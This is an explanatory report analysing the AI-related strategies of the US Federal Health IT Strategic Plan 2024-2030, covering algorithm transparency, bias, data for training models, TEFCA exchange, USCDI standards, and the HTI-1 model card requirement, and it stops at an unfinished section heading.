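# The Federal Health IT Strategic Plan 2024-2030 and its goals for artificial intelligence

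## What is the plan, and what did its predecessor say about AI?

The Federal Health IT Strategic Plan 2024-2030 sets out what US government agencies intend to do with health information technology (health IT), the software and networks that store, exchange and analyse medical information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), coordinates the plan. Most of it concerns moving medical records between hospitals, doctors' offices, public health agencies and patients. Roughly one in ten of its strategies deals with artificial intelligence (AI) or with algorithms more generally. The plan covers AI more than the previous edition did, and ONC named AI, health equity and public health as areas of increased emphasis.

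### The legal duty and the timetable

ONC writes the plan because Congress requires it to under section 3001(c)(3) of the Public Health Service Act, which the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act added in 2009. Under the current text in the U.S. Code's *§ 300jj–11*, the National Coordinator, who heads ONC, must update the plan in consultation with other federal agencies and in collaboration with public and private bodies, then republish it. The update must include "specific objectives, milestones, and metrics" on eight subjects, among them the exchange of health information, privacy and security protections, and the reduction of medical errors and health disparities. It must also include "measurable outcome goals."

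The statute's list of subjects is dated and still includes the use of an electronic health record for every person in the United States by 2014. AI is not on the list, so ONC chose to cover it, and a future National Coordinator could leave it out of the next edition without breaching the statute.

The series of plans predates the statutory duty, since the statute refers to a plan that already existed in June 2008. ONC released another edition in 2011, followed by the *Federal Health IT Strategic Plan 2015–2020* and the 2020–2025 plan. The current edition replaced the 2020–2025 plan more than a year before that plan's term ended.

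HHS released ONC's draft *2024-2030 Federal Health IT Strategic Plan* (2024) on 27 March 2024. In the accompanying post, *Setting Our Sights Toward a Healthier, More Innovative, Data-Driven Future*, Pazinski, Karras and Charles (2024) invited comments until 28 May. ONC received 69, from professional societies, hospitals, insurers, software developers, state bodies and patient advocates. Charles, Lee and Karras (2024) announced the release of the final plan on 30 September, in a second post with the same title.

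The cover of the final plan, ASTP/ONC's *2024-2030 Federal Health IT Strategic Plan* (2024), uses a longer name for the office because HHS had by then added the title Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy (ASTP) to ONC's. The office has since gone back to the name ONC, which it used for its October 2026 rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The AI strategic plan that HHS published in January 2025 is a separate document, not a later version of the health IT plan.

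### How the plan is built

The plan has four goals. Each goal has lettered objectives, and each objective has a table of strategies. The first three goals concern the people who use health IT, and the fourth concerns the policy and technology those people depend on.

| Goal | Main concern | Objectives | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Promote Health and Wellness | The health of individuals, populations and communities | 3 | 16 |
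| 2. Enhance the Delivery and Experience of Care | How patients receive care, how providers deliver it and how health plans pay for it | 5 | 28 |
| 3. Accelerate Research and Innovation | Opportunities for researchers, technology developers and individuals | 3 | 19 |
| 4. Connect the Health System with Health Data | Infrastructure, standards, data sharing, privacy and security | 5 | 31 |

The plan sets out each strategy in two columns. The left column, headed "The federal government plans to", gives an action, and the right column, headed "So that", gives the intended result. Under objective 2D, for instance, the government plans to simplify the electronic paperwork behind payments to providers, so that doctors can cut "note bloat", the padding that makes a patient's record hard to read. An agency can carry out the action itself, but the result also depends on hospitals, companies and patients.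 It therefore matters whether a strategy mentions AI in the action or in the result.

Three terms recur throughout. The first is electronic health information (EHI), which in everyday use means health information about individuals that organisations hold and exchange electronically. The regulatory definition is narrower. According to ONC's *Understanding Electronic Health Information (EHI)*, it covers electronic protected health information that would belong to a "designated record set", roughly the medical, billing and other records that an organisation uses to make decisions about a person. It excludes psychotherapy notes and material compiled for a lawsuit. Protected health information is a term from the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, and ONC's *Say Hi to EHI* explains that it generally means health information that identifies a person. Records properly stripped of identifying details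 therefore fall outside EHI, although developers may well train a model on them.

Certified health IT is software, chiefly electronic health records, that has passed ONC's certification program. To pass, a product must meet functional requirements called certification criteria. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) counts 60 such criteria at the start of 2026. Certification is voluntary under the statute, but few vendors of hospital records could do without it, because federal programs reward hospitals and doctors for using certified records. HHS (2023) reported that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified products. A requirement that applies only to developers of certified software therefore affects most American medical care.

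A decision support intervention (DSI) is a software function that helps a clinician or patient make a decision. Many are simple rules, such as an alert when a doctor prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. A predictive DSI uses a model trained on data, for example to estimate how likely a patient is to develop sepsis. From January 2025, an ONC rule known as HTI-1 required developers who supplied predictive DSIs as part of certified health IT to give users a set of facts about those tools. ONC called this the AI "model card", the name Covington also uses. ONC finalized the removal of the requirement in October 2026.

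The plan gives a working description of AI in an appendix, where ONC lists seven considerations that shaped the document. The description covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet human-defined objectives, and that influence real or virtual environments. It is broad enough to include both a regression model from the 1990s and a chatbot, and the plan does not sort its AI strategies by type of system.

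### What force the plan has

Representatives of more than 25 federal organizations with very different roles in health IT contributed to the plan. In the HHS (2024) release, Micky Tripathi, then the National Coordinator, said these agencies "regulate, purchase, develop, and use health IT". For example, the Veterans Health Administration runs hospitals and was replacing its record system, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention depends on case reports from systems run by others.

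ONC says agencies will use the plan to prioritize resources, coordinate with one another, assess progress and signal priorities to industry. Between the draft and the final version, it added two sentences on the plan's authority. The first states that the plan sets goals, objectives and strategies "for the entire federal government", and the second states that federal organizations "will execute the strategies according to their own missions". The second considerably weakens the first, because no agency has to adopt a strategy it regards as outside its mission. The plan also does not assign strategies to specific agencies, so no particular agency is accountable if a strategy makes no progress.

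The same section of the U.S. Code does give ONC one oversight power, directing the National Coordinator to review federal health IT investments to ensure that federal programs are meeting the plan's objectives. But this power covers only spending inside the government, and it would be hard to fail any program against objectives like "Communities are healthier and safer".

The plan does not bind hospitals, software companies or anyone else outside the government, but it indicates where regulation and money are likely to go. *ONC Shares Draft Federal Health IT Strategic Plan*, by the law firm McCarter & English, points out that ONC also meant the draft to catalyze the private sector. The plan is a useful signal because the agencies behind it can follow up with binding measures, such as certification rules, payment conditions and purchasing contracts. ONC counts on this, and one of the ways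 it promises to measure progress is by whether HHS uses its spending power and regulatory authority to push the industry towards common standards.

The plan's 94 strategies have no budgets, deadlines or numerical targets. The closest any of them comes to a number is the aim, under objective 2E, that users experience "minimal to zero outages". An appendix lists six areas for measuring progress, including the "widespread use" of modern certified software, but ONC sets no baselines, targets or dates for them. It refers readers to its annual reports to Congress for updates.

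It is doubtful that this satisfies a statute that asks for milestones, metrics and measurable outcome goals. In ONC's favour, most of what the six areas describe can be counted, such as how many hospitals use a standard data set or how many networks have joined the national exchange framework. When it released the draft, HHS reported that more than 88% of hospitals electronically sent and obtained patient information and that more than 60% integrated it into their own records. ONC could have turned either figure into a target for 2030. Without one, readers in 2030 will be able to tell whether a number has risen, but will have no agreed way to tell whether it has risen enough. Meg Marshall of the Veterans Health Administration called the draft "an actionable roadmap" in the HHS release, but it gives directions without setting targets for measures like these.

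### AI in the 2020-2025 plan

The 2020-2025 plan is a fair baseline because it was developed and organized in much the same way as the 2024-2030 plan. ONC published it on 30 October 2020. Anthony, Pazinski and Karras (2020), in *2020-2025 Federal Health IT Strategic Plan is Now Available*, report a similar process, with a draft in January of that year, nearly 100 public comments and input from more than 25 agencies. Like the later plan, it has four goals with objectives and strategies, and ONC described its four purposes in almost the same words. Differences in the plans' AI content are therefore unlikely to come from a change of format.

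The 2020-2025 plan mentions AI or machine learning (methods by which a program derives its rules from data) in five places. Three of these are framing: the National Coordinator's opening letter, a passage on new technologies, and the introduction to Goal 3, the research goal. These passages show that ONC anticipated AI, but they don't commit any agency to action, since only the strategies do that in both editions.

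The earlier plan's main discussion of AI is in objective 3b, on research and analysis. There the government committed to studying the effects of machine learning, broadening its use and applying it in the search for targeted therapies, which are treatments fitted to the biology of a particular group of patients. These strategies are aimed at researchers with large collections of health data, and the government's role is to get more people to use machine learning well. Objective 3B of the 2024-2030 plan includes similar versions of all three ideas, and ONC adds that researchers should use machine learning "in ethical ways across more diverse groups".

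The remaining mention of AI in the 2020-2025 plan is in objective 4d, on privacy and security, which includes a strategy to build both into AI. This is the only place where the plan treats AI as a source of risk, and the risk is that an AI system might expose patients' records or let the wrong people see them. Protecting privacy does not prevent a model from giving bad advice, or from giving worse advice to some groups of patients than to others.

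The 2020-2025 plan has no strategy on algorithmic bias or on the transparency of algorithms, meaning what a doctor or patient can find out about how a tool works and what data went into it. The closest it comes is a commitment to study the effects of machine learning, which could in principle have led to research on biased models. But a study produces a general finding, often years later, while a nurse looking at a risk score needs information about that score. The plan's other data strategies aim to widen researchers' access to data, which affects AI only indirectly, by making more training material available.

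The 2020-2025 plan's limited coverage of AI reflects its date rather than carelessness. It came out in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT and three years before ONC's first transparency requirements for predictive algorithms in certified software. Federal health officials then encountered machine learning mostly in research proposals. In spring 2024, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) observed in its comment on the new draft that AI featured in all four goals, whereas the older plan had AI strategies under only two.

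None of the measures ONC proposed in the 2020-2025 plan's five areas of progress concerns AI. The 2024-2030 plan has one that does, under certified health IT, which tracks the availability of information on how a predictive decision support intervention "was designed, developed, trained, evaluated, and should be used".

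## What does the plan say about responsible use and transparent algorithms?

The final plan covers AI under all four of its goals rather than in a separate chapter. Eight strategies under those goals concern how people in health care use AI, what they can find out about it and whether it is fair to patients. The table summarizes each strategy and lists what ONC changed after publishing the draft in March 2024.

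| Objective | The government plans to | So that | Change from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Promote education and transparency about AI and the ways health care applies its outputs | Individuals and providers know more about AI, including its performance, quality and privacy practices | Added the application of outputs |
| 2A | Increase transparency about the health data behind algorithm-based DSIs | Providers, patients and other users have confidence that the tools make treatment safer and more accurate | Added patients and other users |
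| 2D | Promote safe, secure and responsible use of AI tools and standards | Providers and patients can expect trustworthy results and better, more streamlined care | Added security, standards and a footnote; rewrote the result |
| 2D | Promote automation tools in workflows that require judgment | AI and similar tools relieve users of routine tasks | New strategy |
| 3B | Promote transparency, for providers and patients, about the development and use of AI algorithms | Users understand how AI systems work, what kinds of data trained them and how they figure in decisions | Added providers and patients, training data and decision-making |
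| 3C | Address algorithmic discrimination | Researchers and other users identify best practices and monitor algorithms | None |
| 4A | Work with the private sector on standards, including any that may address AI bias | Standards and certification criteria improve and spread | Added AI bias and unintended harm |
| 4E | Advance forecasting and predictive analytics in public health | Decisions on outbreaks and other threats are efficient and effective | None |

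Most of the plan's AI content is new since 2020. The 2020-2025 plan had AI strategies only for research and for privacy and security, so it has no counterpart to the new strategies on education, transparency, discrimination and bias in standards, or to the idea of using AI to take over routine tasks. The responsible-use strategy is only partly new, because the earlier commitment to build privacy and security into AI overlaps with the word "secure" in the new one. The forecasting strategy is weak evidence of a new approach to AI, since it mentions neither AI nor machine learning, and health departments were forecasting epidemics with ordinary statistics long before machine learning was common. ONC also attaches no condition on transparency or fairness to that strategy.

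### From efficient care to trustworthy results

The responsible-use strategy in 2D changed the most. In the draft, ONC paired the safe and responsible use of AI tools with the result that providers and patients would experience "streamlined, more efficient care delivery supported by Decision Support Interventions". The action was about safety but the result was about speed, so a hospital could have achieved the result with a tool that was fast but often wrong.

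The final plan says providers and patients "can expect trustworthy, relevant, and representative results from AI tools" and puts efficiency second. It also drops the reference to DSIs, which widens the strategy from software that helps people make decisions to AI tools of any kind, such as a program that drafts a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit.

ONC does not define any of the three adjectives, though a footnote to the strategy offers a reference point for "trustworthy" by citing the AI Risk Management Framework as an example. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, published this voluntary framework in January 2023 for organisations in any industry that build or use AI. NIST describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective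 of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The framework groups the work of achieving these characteristics into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Managers govern the risk by deciding who is responsible for the model and who may switch it off. Staff map the risk by writing down what the model is for, which patients it will cover, at what point in their work nurses will see the score, and what happens when the model misses a case or raises a false alarm. They measure the risk by testing the model on the hospital's own patients, counting the cases it catches and the false alarms it raises, checking whether it performs worse for some groups, and repeating the tests once the model is in use. They manage the risk by acting on the results,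 which might mean changing the alarm threshold, limiting the model to certain wards or withdrawing it.

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. One hospital might tolerate nine false alarms for every real case of sepsis and another only two, and both could follow the framework if they chose their limit deliberately and checked the model against it. The footnote therefore gives "responsible use" a procedural meaning, in which a hospital puts somebody in charge, knows what the tool is for, tests it and acts on the results. This meaning is useful, and the draft did not provide one. But ONC cites the framework only as an example and commits no agency to using it.

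"Representative" is harder to interpret. A data set is representative if the patients in it resemble the people a model will be used for, but the term doesn't apply to a single patient's risk score. ONC probably meant that developers should train models on representative data so that the scores are equally reliable across patient groups.

### Patients, training data and automation

ONC also widened the audience for transparency. In the draft, strategy 2A was meant to give health care providers confidence in decision support tools, and the final version adds patients and other users. Under 3B, ONC now wants transparency "for providers and patients". The draft's 3B result technically covered patients too, because it included "other health IT users", and both versions define health IT users to include patients. But it concerned how AI systems work "in their practice", which makes sense mainly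 for clinicians. Naming patients matters because they need different information. A table of error rates may be enough for a hospital's analysts but mean little to a patient who wants to know why a computer flagged her as high-risk.

The new wording of 3B also helps with an ambiguity in 2A, under which the government plans to increase transparency about health data that "goes into" a DSI. That phrase could mean the records developers used to train the model or the readings a nurse enters for a patient. In 3B, ONC now specifies that users should understand what kinds of data AI systems learn from. A cardiologist who finds out that a model's training data came almost entirely from men can then treat its scores for women with more caution.

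The cardiologist's case also shows a problem with 2A, where ONC expects transparency to produce confidence. Good information about a poor tool should reduce confidence in it. Her doubts would count as a failure under 2A, even though they serve the purpose of 3B, which is to mitigate "biases, risks, and inaccuracies".

Under 4A, ONC added that agencies will look for opportunities where standards may "address AI bias". Health IT standards are shared formats and definitions that let one system read another's records. If every hospital recorded patients' race and language in the same form, a developer could check across many hospitals whether a model makes more mistakes with some groups. But ONC commits agencies only to looking for such opportunities. The strategy's intended result is wider use of better standards and certification criteria, which agencies could achieve without any standard that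 addresses bias.

ONC left the strategy on algorithmic discrimination under 3C unchanged from the draft. The action is to "address" such discrimination, with no indication of how. The stated result is that researchers and other users identify best practices and monitor algorithms to make sure they support "intended goals and outcomes". An algorithm can support its intended goals and still discriminate. For example, an insurer might look for patients who need extra help by using a model that predicts who will cost the most next year. The model may predict costs well, as its designers intended, and still overlook poor patients who are just as sick but have received less treatment. A related strategy in 3C, also unchanged, concerns bias in the guidelines used in health IT, so ONC did not confine the problem to machine learning.

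The automation strategy in 2D is entirely new, and its action and result do not match. The government plans to promote automation in workflows "that require judgment in care planning and delivery", but the intended result is that users have tools that relieve them of "routine tasks". ONC's examples of such tools are AI and natural language processing (software that works with ordinary written or spoken language). On a charitable reading, ONC wants software to handle routine work such as filling in a discharge form, so that the nurse has more time to judge whether a frail patient can safely go home. But the action would also cover software that makes that judgment, and ONC does not distinguish between the two uses, for example by requiring a clinician to confirm what the tool recommends.

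ECRI (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, warned about this kind of drift in its comment on the draft, before the automation strategy existed. It wrote that sellers often market AI tools as decision support, but clinicians have more and more variables to deal with, and the tools "can quickly become decision-making tools".

### What commenters asked for

ECRI nonetheless supported the aim of safe and responsible use. The Healthcare Leadership Council (2024), a coalition of chief executives from hospitals, insurers, drug makers and technology companies, was more enthusiastic. In its letter, it called AI's potential to support decisions and cut administrative work "too great to ignore" and proposed no further safeguards for AI tools. The EHR Association, the trade group for developers of electronic health records, wanted guidelines that "balance innovation with risk management",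 according to For The Record's *EHR Association Provides Feedback on Federal HIT Strategic Plan* (2024). That remark was about privacy and security in general.

AMIA's requests are the easiest to compare with the final text because it proposed exact wording. It asked ONC to extend the 1B strategy to how the outputs of AI "are applied across the healthcare ecosystem", and the final plan contains almost the same phrase. It also asked ONC to promote the NIST framework, which now appears in the 2D footnote. For 4A, it proposed regulatory standards on safety and efficacy that would "minimize undo and unintended harm", presumably meaning "undue". In the final plan, standards may "minimize or undo unintended harm", but the plan omits regulatory standards on safety and efficacy. ONC states that the final plan reflects feedback from a wide range of organisations but does not credit any edit to a particular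 comment, so the similarities do not prove where the wording came from.

Another AMIA proposal has no equivalent in the final plan. Under 4E, the government plans to improve the detection of harm from drugs, vaccines and medical devices that are already on the market. AMIA wanted the strategy to cover health IT products as well, which would have included AI tools that do not count as medical devices. ECRI criticized the arrangements for devices themselves. It wrote that about 90% of AI-enabled devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. ECRI said this is not enough to determine whether the devices are safe and effective.

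The Health IT End-Users Alliance (2024), whose members include the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians, focused on how doctors would use information about AI. It wanted ONC to decide with users which facts developers should disclose about a decision support intervention, and to include assessments of possible bias among them. It also wanted developers to write plain-language descriptions that doctors could use with patients, and to agree on effective ways to display the information, because it could be hard to use if displays varied widely between products. ONC named patients as an audience, but the final plan has no strategy on plain language or a common display.

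The American College of Surgeons (2024) was more concerned with whether the algorithms work. It suggested a checklist of testing steps that developers and researchers would have to complete, and external validation on data from varied practices and populations. It wanted the checks repeated periodically after a tool goes into use because, it wrote, many digital tools had led to discrimination in use despite earlier testing.

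The Joint Commission (2024), which accredits hospitals, already had similar requirements. In January 2024 it launched a voluntary certification for hospitals on the responsible use of health data. A certified hospital must test the algorithms it develops, at the start and at intervals, and document their appropriate uses and accuracy thresholds. It must also confirm that any algorithm, including one from an outside company, has been tested on the specific population it serves.

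Both organisations had an interest, since the surgeons offered to validate products for surgery and the Joint Commission was promoting its own certificate. Even so, the certification is evidence that an organisation can write down testing requirements without setting one accuracy figure for every tool. ONC's changes to vocabulary and audience are close to what commenters wanted, but the final plan does not include a checklist, external validation or testing on local patients.

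### Who has to disclose what?

The plan does not require anyone to disclose anything. It assigns every action to the federal government, and the verbs in its AI strategies are "promote", "increase", "address", "collaborate" and "advance". ONC names who should be informed and, in general terms, what they should know, but not who should inform them. If a hospital asks a developer what data it used to train a model, the developer can refuse without violating the plan.

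Responsible use has similar gaps. Under 1B, ONC wants transparency about performance but does not define acceptable performance, so a tool with a 40% error rate would satisfy it as long as the rate was made public. ONC mentions ongoing monitoring of algorithms only under 3C, as something that researchers and other users "can" do, and gives no one a duty to do it. A model can become less accurate as patients or medical practice change, and a clinic with three doctors is unlikely to have enough staff or cases to notice. No agency is responsible for making sure that someone else does.

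ONC's position is that a strategic plan is the wrong place for such detail. Peter Karras, a deputy director in ONC's planning division, told the office's advisory committee in May 2024 that the plan states the outcomes the government wants and leaves "the how" to implementation (ONC, *Health Information Technology Advisory Committee (HITAC) Meeting*, transcript, 2024). He said ONC had tried to make the text "authority agnostic" because agencies have different powers and can reach the same outcome in different ways.

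This is a fair answer about numbers, because an error rate that is tolerable in a program that schedules appointments would be dangerous in one that reads scans, and an agency writing a rule can take evidence on each. It is less convincing about everything else, because ONC was specific elsewhere in the plan. Under 4D, it names three sets of cybersecurity practices, one of them also from NIST, and plans to give health care organisations guidance and resources for adopting such practices. ONC could have written the AI strategy the same way, naming NIST's AI framework in the action instead of a footnote, without imposing any requirements.

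Leaving the detail to rules also works only if the rules exist and agencies can enforce them. Anna McCollister, who sits on the committee as a patient, asked whether the agencies had the legal authority, enforcement powers and budget to carry out the plan. Karras replied that the agencies had written it with their existing programs and powers in mind, but that they might need more money.

Another member, Mark Sendak of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, praised HTI-1, the rule behind the model card requirement. But he pointed out that it did not cover algorithms that companies distribute outside electronic record systems, or chatbots that patients consult on their own. He wanted ONC to identify such gaps publicly and explain how the government meant to fill them. The final plan identifies neither gap. The 1B strategy is broad enough to include a patient who asks a chatbot about chest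 pain, but ONC does not say what the company should tell that patient about the chatbot's performance.

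## What does the plan say about the data that AI is built from?

Developers train most medical AI on thousands or millions of past cases, so the supply of records largely determines what they can build. ONC addresses that supply indirectly, in strategies on research and data exchange. None of the plan's 94 strategies includes AI training as a reason to give anyone access to health data.

Under Goal 3, ONC counts developers among the users who should have "appropriate access to high-quality health data", and four of the six strategies under objective 3A mention technology developers in their results. Together with the call for ethical machine learning under objective 3B, this implies that people will train models on the data, but ONC sets no conditions for doing so.

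Most strategies under 3A give a purpose for access, usually clinical research or the study of patient outcomes, but the strategy on large datasets does not. Its intended result is that technology developers protect sensitive information while "supporting appropriate access to large volumes of health data". It does not specify who should get access.

### From patient record to training set

Data used to train a model should record the same fact in the same form every time. If one hospital stores weight in pounds and another in kilograms, a model trained on their combined records will learn false patterns unless the units are converted first. ONC addresses this problem with the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI), a common list of data elements, which are single pieces of data such as a first name. ONC's *United States Core Data for Interoperability Version 7* (2026) groups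 these elements into classes by theme.

The list has grown quickly, from 52 elements in the first version (ASTP/ONC, *Draft USCDI v7 Overview*, 2026) to 156 in the draft of version 7 (ONC, *USCDI Draft v7 Information Session*, 2026). The final version 7 came out on 23 July 2026 with 31 new or substantially revised elements (ONC standards bulletin, 2026).

Some of these additions would also improve training data, though ONC justifies them by their benefits to patient care. "Medication Administration" records the drugs a patient was actually given. A model trained only on orders could learn from doses that nobody received. "Tobacco and Nicotine Product Use" replaces "Smoking Status" so software can record vaping as well as cigarettes. "Diagnostic Imaging Reference" provides a link to a scan, though ONC notes that another hospital may not be able to retrieve the image.

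New data elements take years to reach ordinary records. Certification requires developers to make their software able to exchange an element, but it doesn't require clinics to record it. In January 2026, certain certification criteria still required version 3, according to ASTP/ONC's *Draft United States Core Data for Interoperability Version 7* (2026), although developers have been allowed to use version 6 since August. The delay should be shorter for 15 of the 31 additions in version 7, because they already appear in specifications that certified software has to follow.

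Once the data are in a standard form, hospitals need a way to send them. The Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) standard divides a record into small units, such as one lab result or one prescription, which other programs can request through an application programming interface (API). Certified software can also export the records of a hospital's entire patient population, which is closer to what a developer needs to train a model. In its October 2026 rule, ONC said it would build certification around FHIR interfaces and looked forward to combining them with Model Context Protocol, a standard for supplying outside information to language models. That would help a trained model read a patient's record, which is different from training a model on many patients' records.

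The next step is exchange between organisations that do not share a network. Under 4B, the government plans to advance the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), a nationwide set of common rules and technology. A clinic joins through one of several large networks, which connect directly to each other and pass requests between their members. TEFCA had carried about 10 million documents before 2025 and 464 million by the end of that year, according to ONC's *Data Liquidity, Affordability, and Access*. HHS announced in June 2026 that the total had reached one billion records. More than 110,000 clinical sites were connected when the Department of Veterans Affairs and the military health system joined in November, according to *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care* (Pennic, 2026).

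Developers can make little use of this traffic as training data. Every TEFCA request must carry a code for its purpose. ASTP/ONC's *Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) Update* (2026) lists treatment, payment, health care operations, public health, government benefits and individuals' access to their own records. It does not list research or AI training. A hospital might argue that building a model to reduce falls on its own wards is quality improvement, which counts as operations. A company building a product for sale would find that argument much harder to make. ONC expects to add purposes, so this could change, but the final plan's measures of progress list the same six.

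TEFCA already supplies AI systems with records. In November 2026, Pennic (2026) reported in *Oscar Health and HealthEx Leverage TEFCA Individual Access to Bring Medical Records* that the insurer Oscar Health would use individual access to bring members' records into its app, where they support its AI assistant. The assistant can answer a member's questions by reading that member's history, without anyone retraining the underlying model on it.

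ONC also wants to link datasets, which means matching records about the same person from different sources. Under 3A, the government plans to streamline the use of linked health and human services data. A researcher could then check whether patients in temporary housing return to hospital more often, which hospital records alone might not show. ONC also wants researchers and developers to have genetic, medical device, patient-reported and environmental data.

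### Consent, governance and de-identification

Under 3A, ONC wants people to be able to share their records for research through apps, with a consent process that follows their preferences. In a strategy under 3C, ONC calls for consent to data collection and an understanding of how others will use the data, but only "as appropriate". It does not explain when consent would be inappropriate or unnecessary, or consider whether consent to research covers a model that a company later sells. Withdrawing consent is also harder with AI, because deleting a patient's record from a database does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

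Governance means the rules on who may see a dataset, for what purpose, and who decides. For example, a cancer registry could let outside developers run their programs on its computers and take away only the results. It could also send out copies of its data under a contract, but it would then have much less control over what happens to the data. The strategy on large datasets would fit either arrangement.

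De-identification removes the details that show whose record it is. HIPAA counts records as de-identified if an organisation removes 18 listed kinds of identifier or if an expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The organisation can then sell the records to a company that trains models, because HIPAA no longer restricts what it does with them. Under 3B, the government plans to protect such records from re-identification, which means working out who a patient is from the details that remain. A rare disease, a year of birth and a state might be enough to identify a patient whom a newspaper has written about.

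Several of ONC's other aims make privacy harder to protect. Doctors' notes can contain names and family stories where a program fails to check. Genetic data are distinctive by nature. Linking datasets requires a way to tell that two records belong to the same person, and the combined record is easier to recognise than either record alone. ONC lists these aims alongside its promise of privacy but doesn't rank them or explain how an agency should choose when they conflict.

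Provenance is the history of a piece of data, such as who entered it, when, and with what device. It lets a developer trace a cluster of impossible blood pressure readings to one faulty machine, or separate notes that a doctor wrote from notes that software drafted. Under 4A, ONC plans to promote provenance to improve data quality. AMIA (2026) still asked for better provenance in its comments on the draft of USCDI version 7.

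### Why it matters who is in the data

ONC's objective 3C covers research data that includes underrepresented groups, including rural patients. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict which patients will return to hospital within a month, and 90% of the patients in the training records live in cities. The model learns to treat a missed follow-up appointment as a warning sign. That sign works well in cities but is less reliable for rural patients, many of whom miss appointments simply because the clinic is two hours away.

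The developer then tests the model on 1,000 new patients in the same proportions:

| Patients | Number tested | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Rural | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 915 | 91.5% |

A hospital that serves only rural patients like these should expect an accuracy of about 60%, but if it sees only the overall figure, it has no reason to suspect a problem. The failure is also harder to detect when the group is small, because with only 10 rural patients in the test, the developer could not reliably tell 60% accuracy from 80%.

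The remedies are to collect more records from the smaller group and to report accuracy separately for each group. The strategies in 3C support the first remedy by matching people to research studies, involving communities in research design and expanding research infrastructure. ONC sets no minimum number of patients that a dataset should include from each group. The related strategy on algorithmic discrimination includes monitoring but not separate accuracy results for each group.

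Collecting data through apps could make the imbalance worse, because people need a suitable phone, a connection and some trust in the app to share their records that way. ONC has strategies on affordable phones and broadband, which would help with access but not necessarily with trust.

Separate results for each group also require records that show which group a patient belongs to. In March 2025, ONC stopped enforcing certification requirements for certain elements of USCDI version 3, in line with an executive order on sex and gender identity. In April 2026, AMIA asked for more social and environmental factors in USCDI. In the final version 7, ONC instead folded three elements on social circumstances, such as housing or food, into the broader categories of goals, problems and procedures. Hospitals can still exchange this information, but developers may have to pick it out from a patient's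 other goals and problems.

### What changed from the draft and from 2020

The final plan emphasizes data quality more than ONC's *Draft 2024-2030 Federal Health IT Strategic Plan* (2024) did, and it promises less on privacy.

| Where | Draft | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
| Objective 3A | Appropriate access to health data | Appropriate access to "high-quality" health data |
| 3A, large datasets | Developers support access | Developers support "appropriate" access |
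| 3A, common data elements | Look for ways to harmonize them | Also evaluate their accuracy |
| 3B, new analytic approaches | No kind of data named | "Structured and unstructured data" |
| 4A, governance and provenance | Better data quality and enforced privacy and security policies | Better data quality and fewer errors |
| 1A, privacy | Protect EHI beyond what existing law covers | Protect EHI when federal law requires it |

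The addition to 3B matters most for current AI. Structured data, such as a temperature or a diagnosis code, sit in fixed fields. Unstructured data include doctors' notes, which language models can now read, so the new wording opens a much larger part of the record to analysis. "High-quality" and "appropriate" are weaker additions because ONC defines neither. In 3A, "appropriate" was already in the objective, and ONC only repeated it in the strategy on large datasets.

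Most of the agenda for research data is older than either version. The 2020-2025 plan already included secure access to large datasets, harmonized data elements, consent through apps and data governance, and all four reappear under Objective 3A. Representation now has its own objective, with seven strategies, and ONC added data quality to the plan's stated purposes. ONC therefore kept a program designed mainly for medical research and improved it in ways that also suit AI developers. This explains why the plan covers obtaining and combining data at length but has almost nothing on the terms for training a commercial product.

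### Who may train a commercial model?

A company that wants medical records for training can buy de-identified ones, work with a hospital under contract, or ask patients for theirs. ONC does not settle when each of these is acceptable, whether patients should be told, or whether patients or hospitals should share in the profits.

Health data is becoming easier to get through patients. In November 2026, HHS finalized a HIPAA rule that gives organisations 15 days to answer a records request, half the previous limit, and requires free transfers to personal health apps (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). This supports the plan's aim of giving people control over their own information. But HIPAA generally does not cover an app that a patient chooses independently of a doctor or insurer, so what the app's company may do with the records depends largely on its terms of service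 and consumer protection law.

In the draft, ONC wrote that people could expect protection for their health information "no matter where and how it is used". The final plan drops that promise, and ONC explains in a footnote that the duty to protect EHI under HIPAA ends once HIPAA no longer covers the information. ONC now wants people to understand which safeguards apply. The new text is more honest, since ONC could not have kept the earlier promise without new law, but it leaves patients to read the terms of service themselves. ONC also added consent mechanisms to a strategy under 4D, without specifying what they should cover.

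Someone has to check that people follow the rules limiting the use of records, because a purpose code is only the requester's own statement of why it wants a record. Paubox's *HHS adds oversight contractor after litigation over patient record misuse* describes lawsuits alleging that some network participants obtained records for purposes other than treatment. Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* lists a case brought by Epic, a large maker of record software, in which GuardDog Telehealth admitted to improper record sharing. In June 2026, ONC hired a contractor to verify that TEFCA participants follow the rules and began additional reviews of the networks and their members, according to MeriTalk.

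Federal law also forbids information blocking, which means unreasonably obstructing the exchange of EHI. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that ONC put off its proposals to change the information blocking rules. These rules are of limited help to AI developers, who cannot use them to demand properly de-identified records because such records are not EHI. Hospitals, insurers and software companies that hold large collections therefore decide, mostly by contract, which developers get training data and at what price.

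## What has become of the AI goals since 2024?

The plan's one measure of progress for AI tracks whether certified health IT gives users information on how a developer built and tested a predictive DSI and how to use it. The measure relied on HTI-1, which required developers to supply this information from January 2025. ONC has since decided to end the requirement on 28 December 2026.

### What HTI-1 gave a hospital

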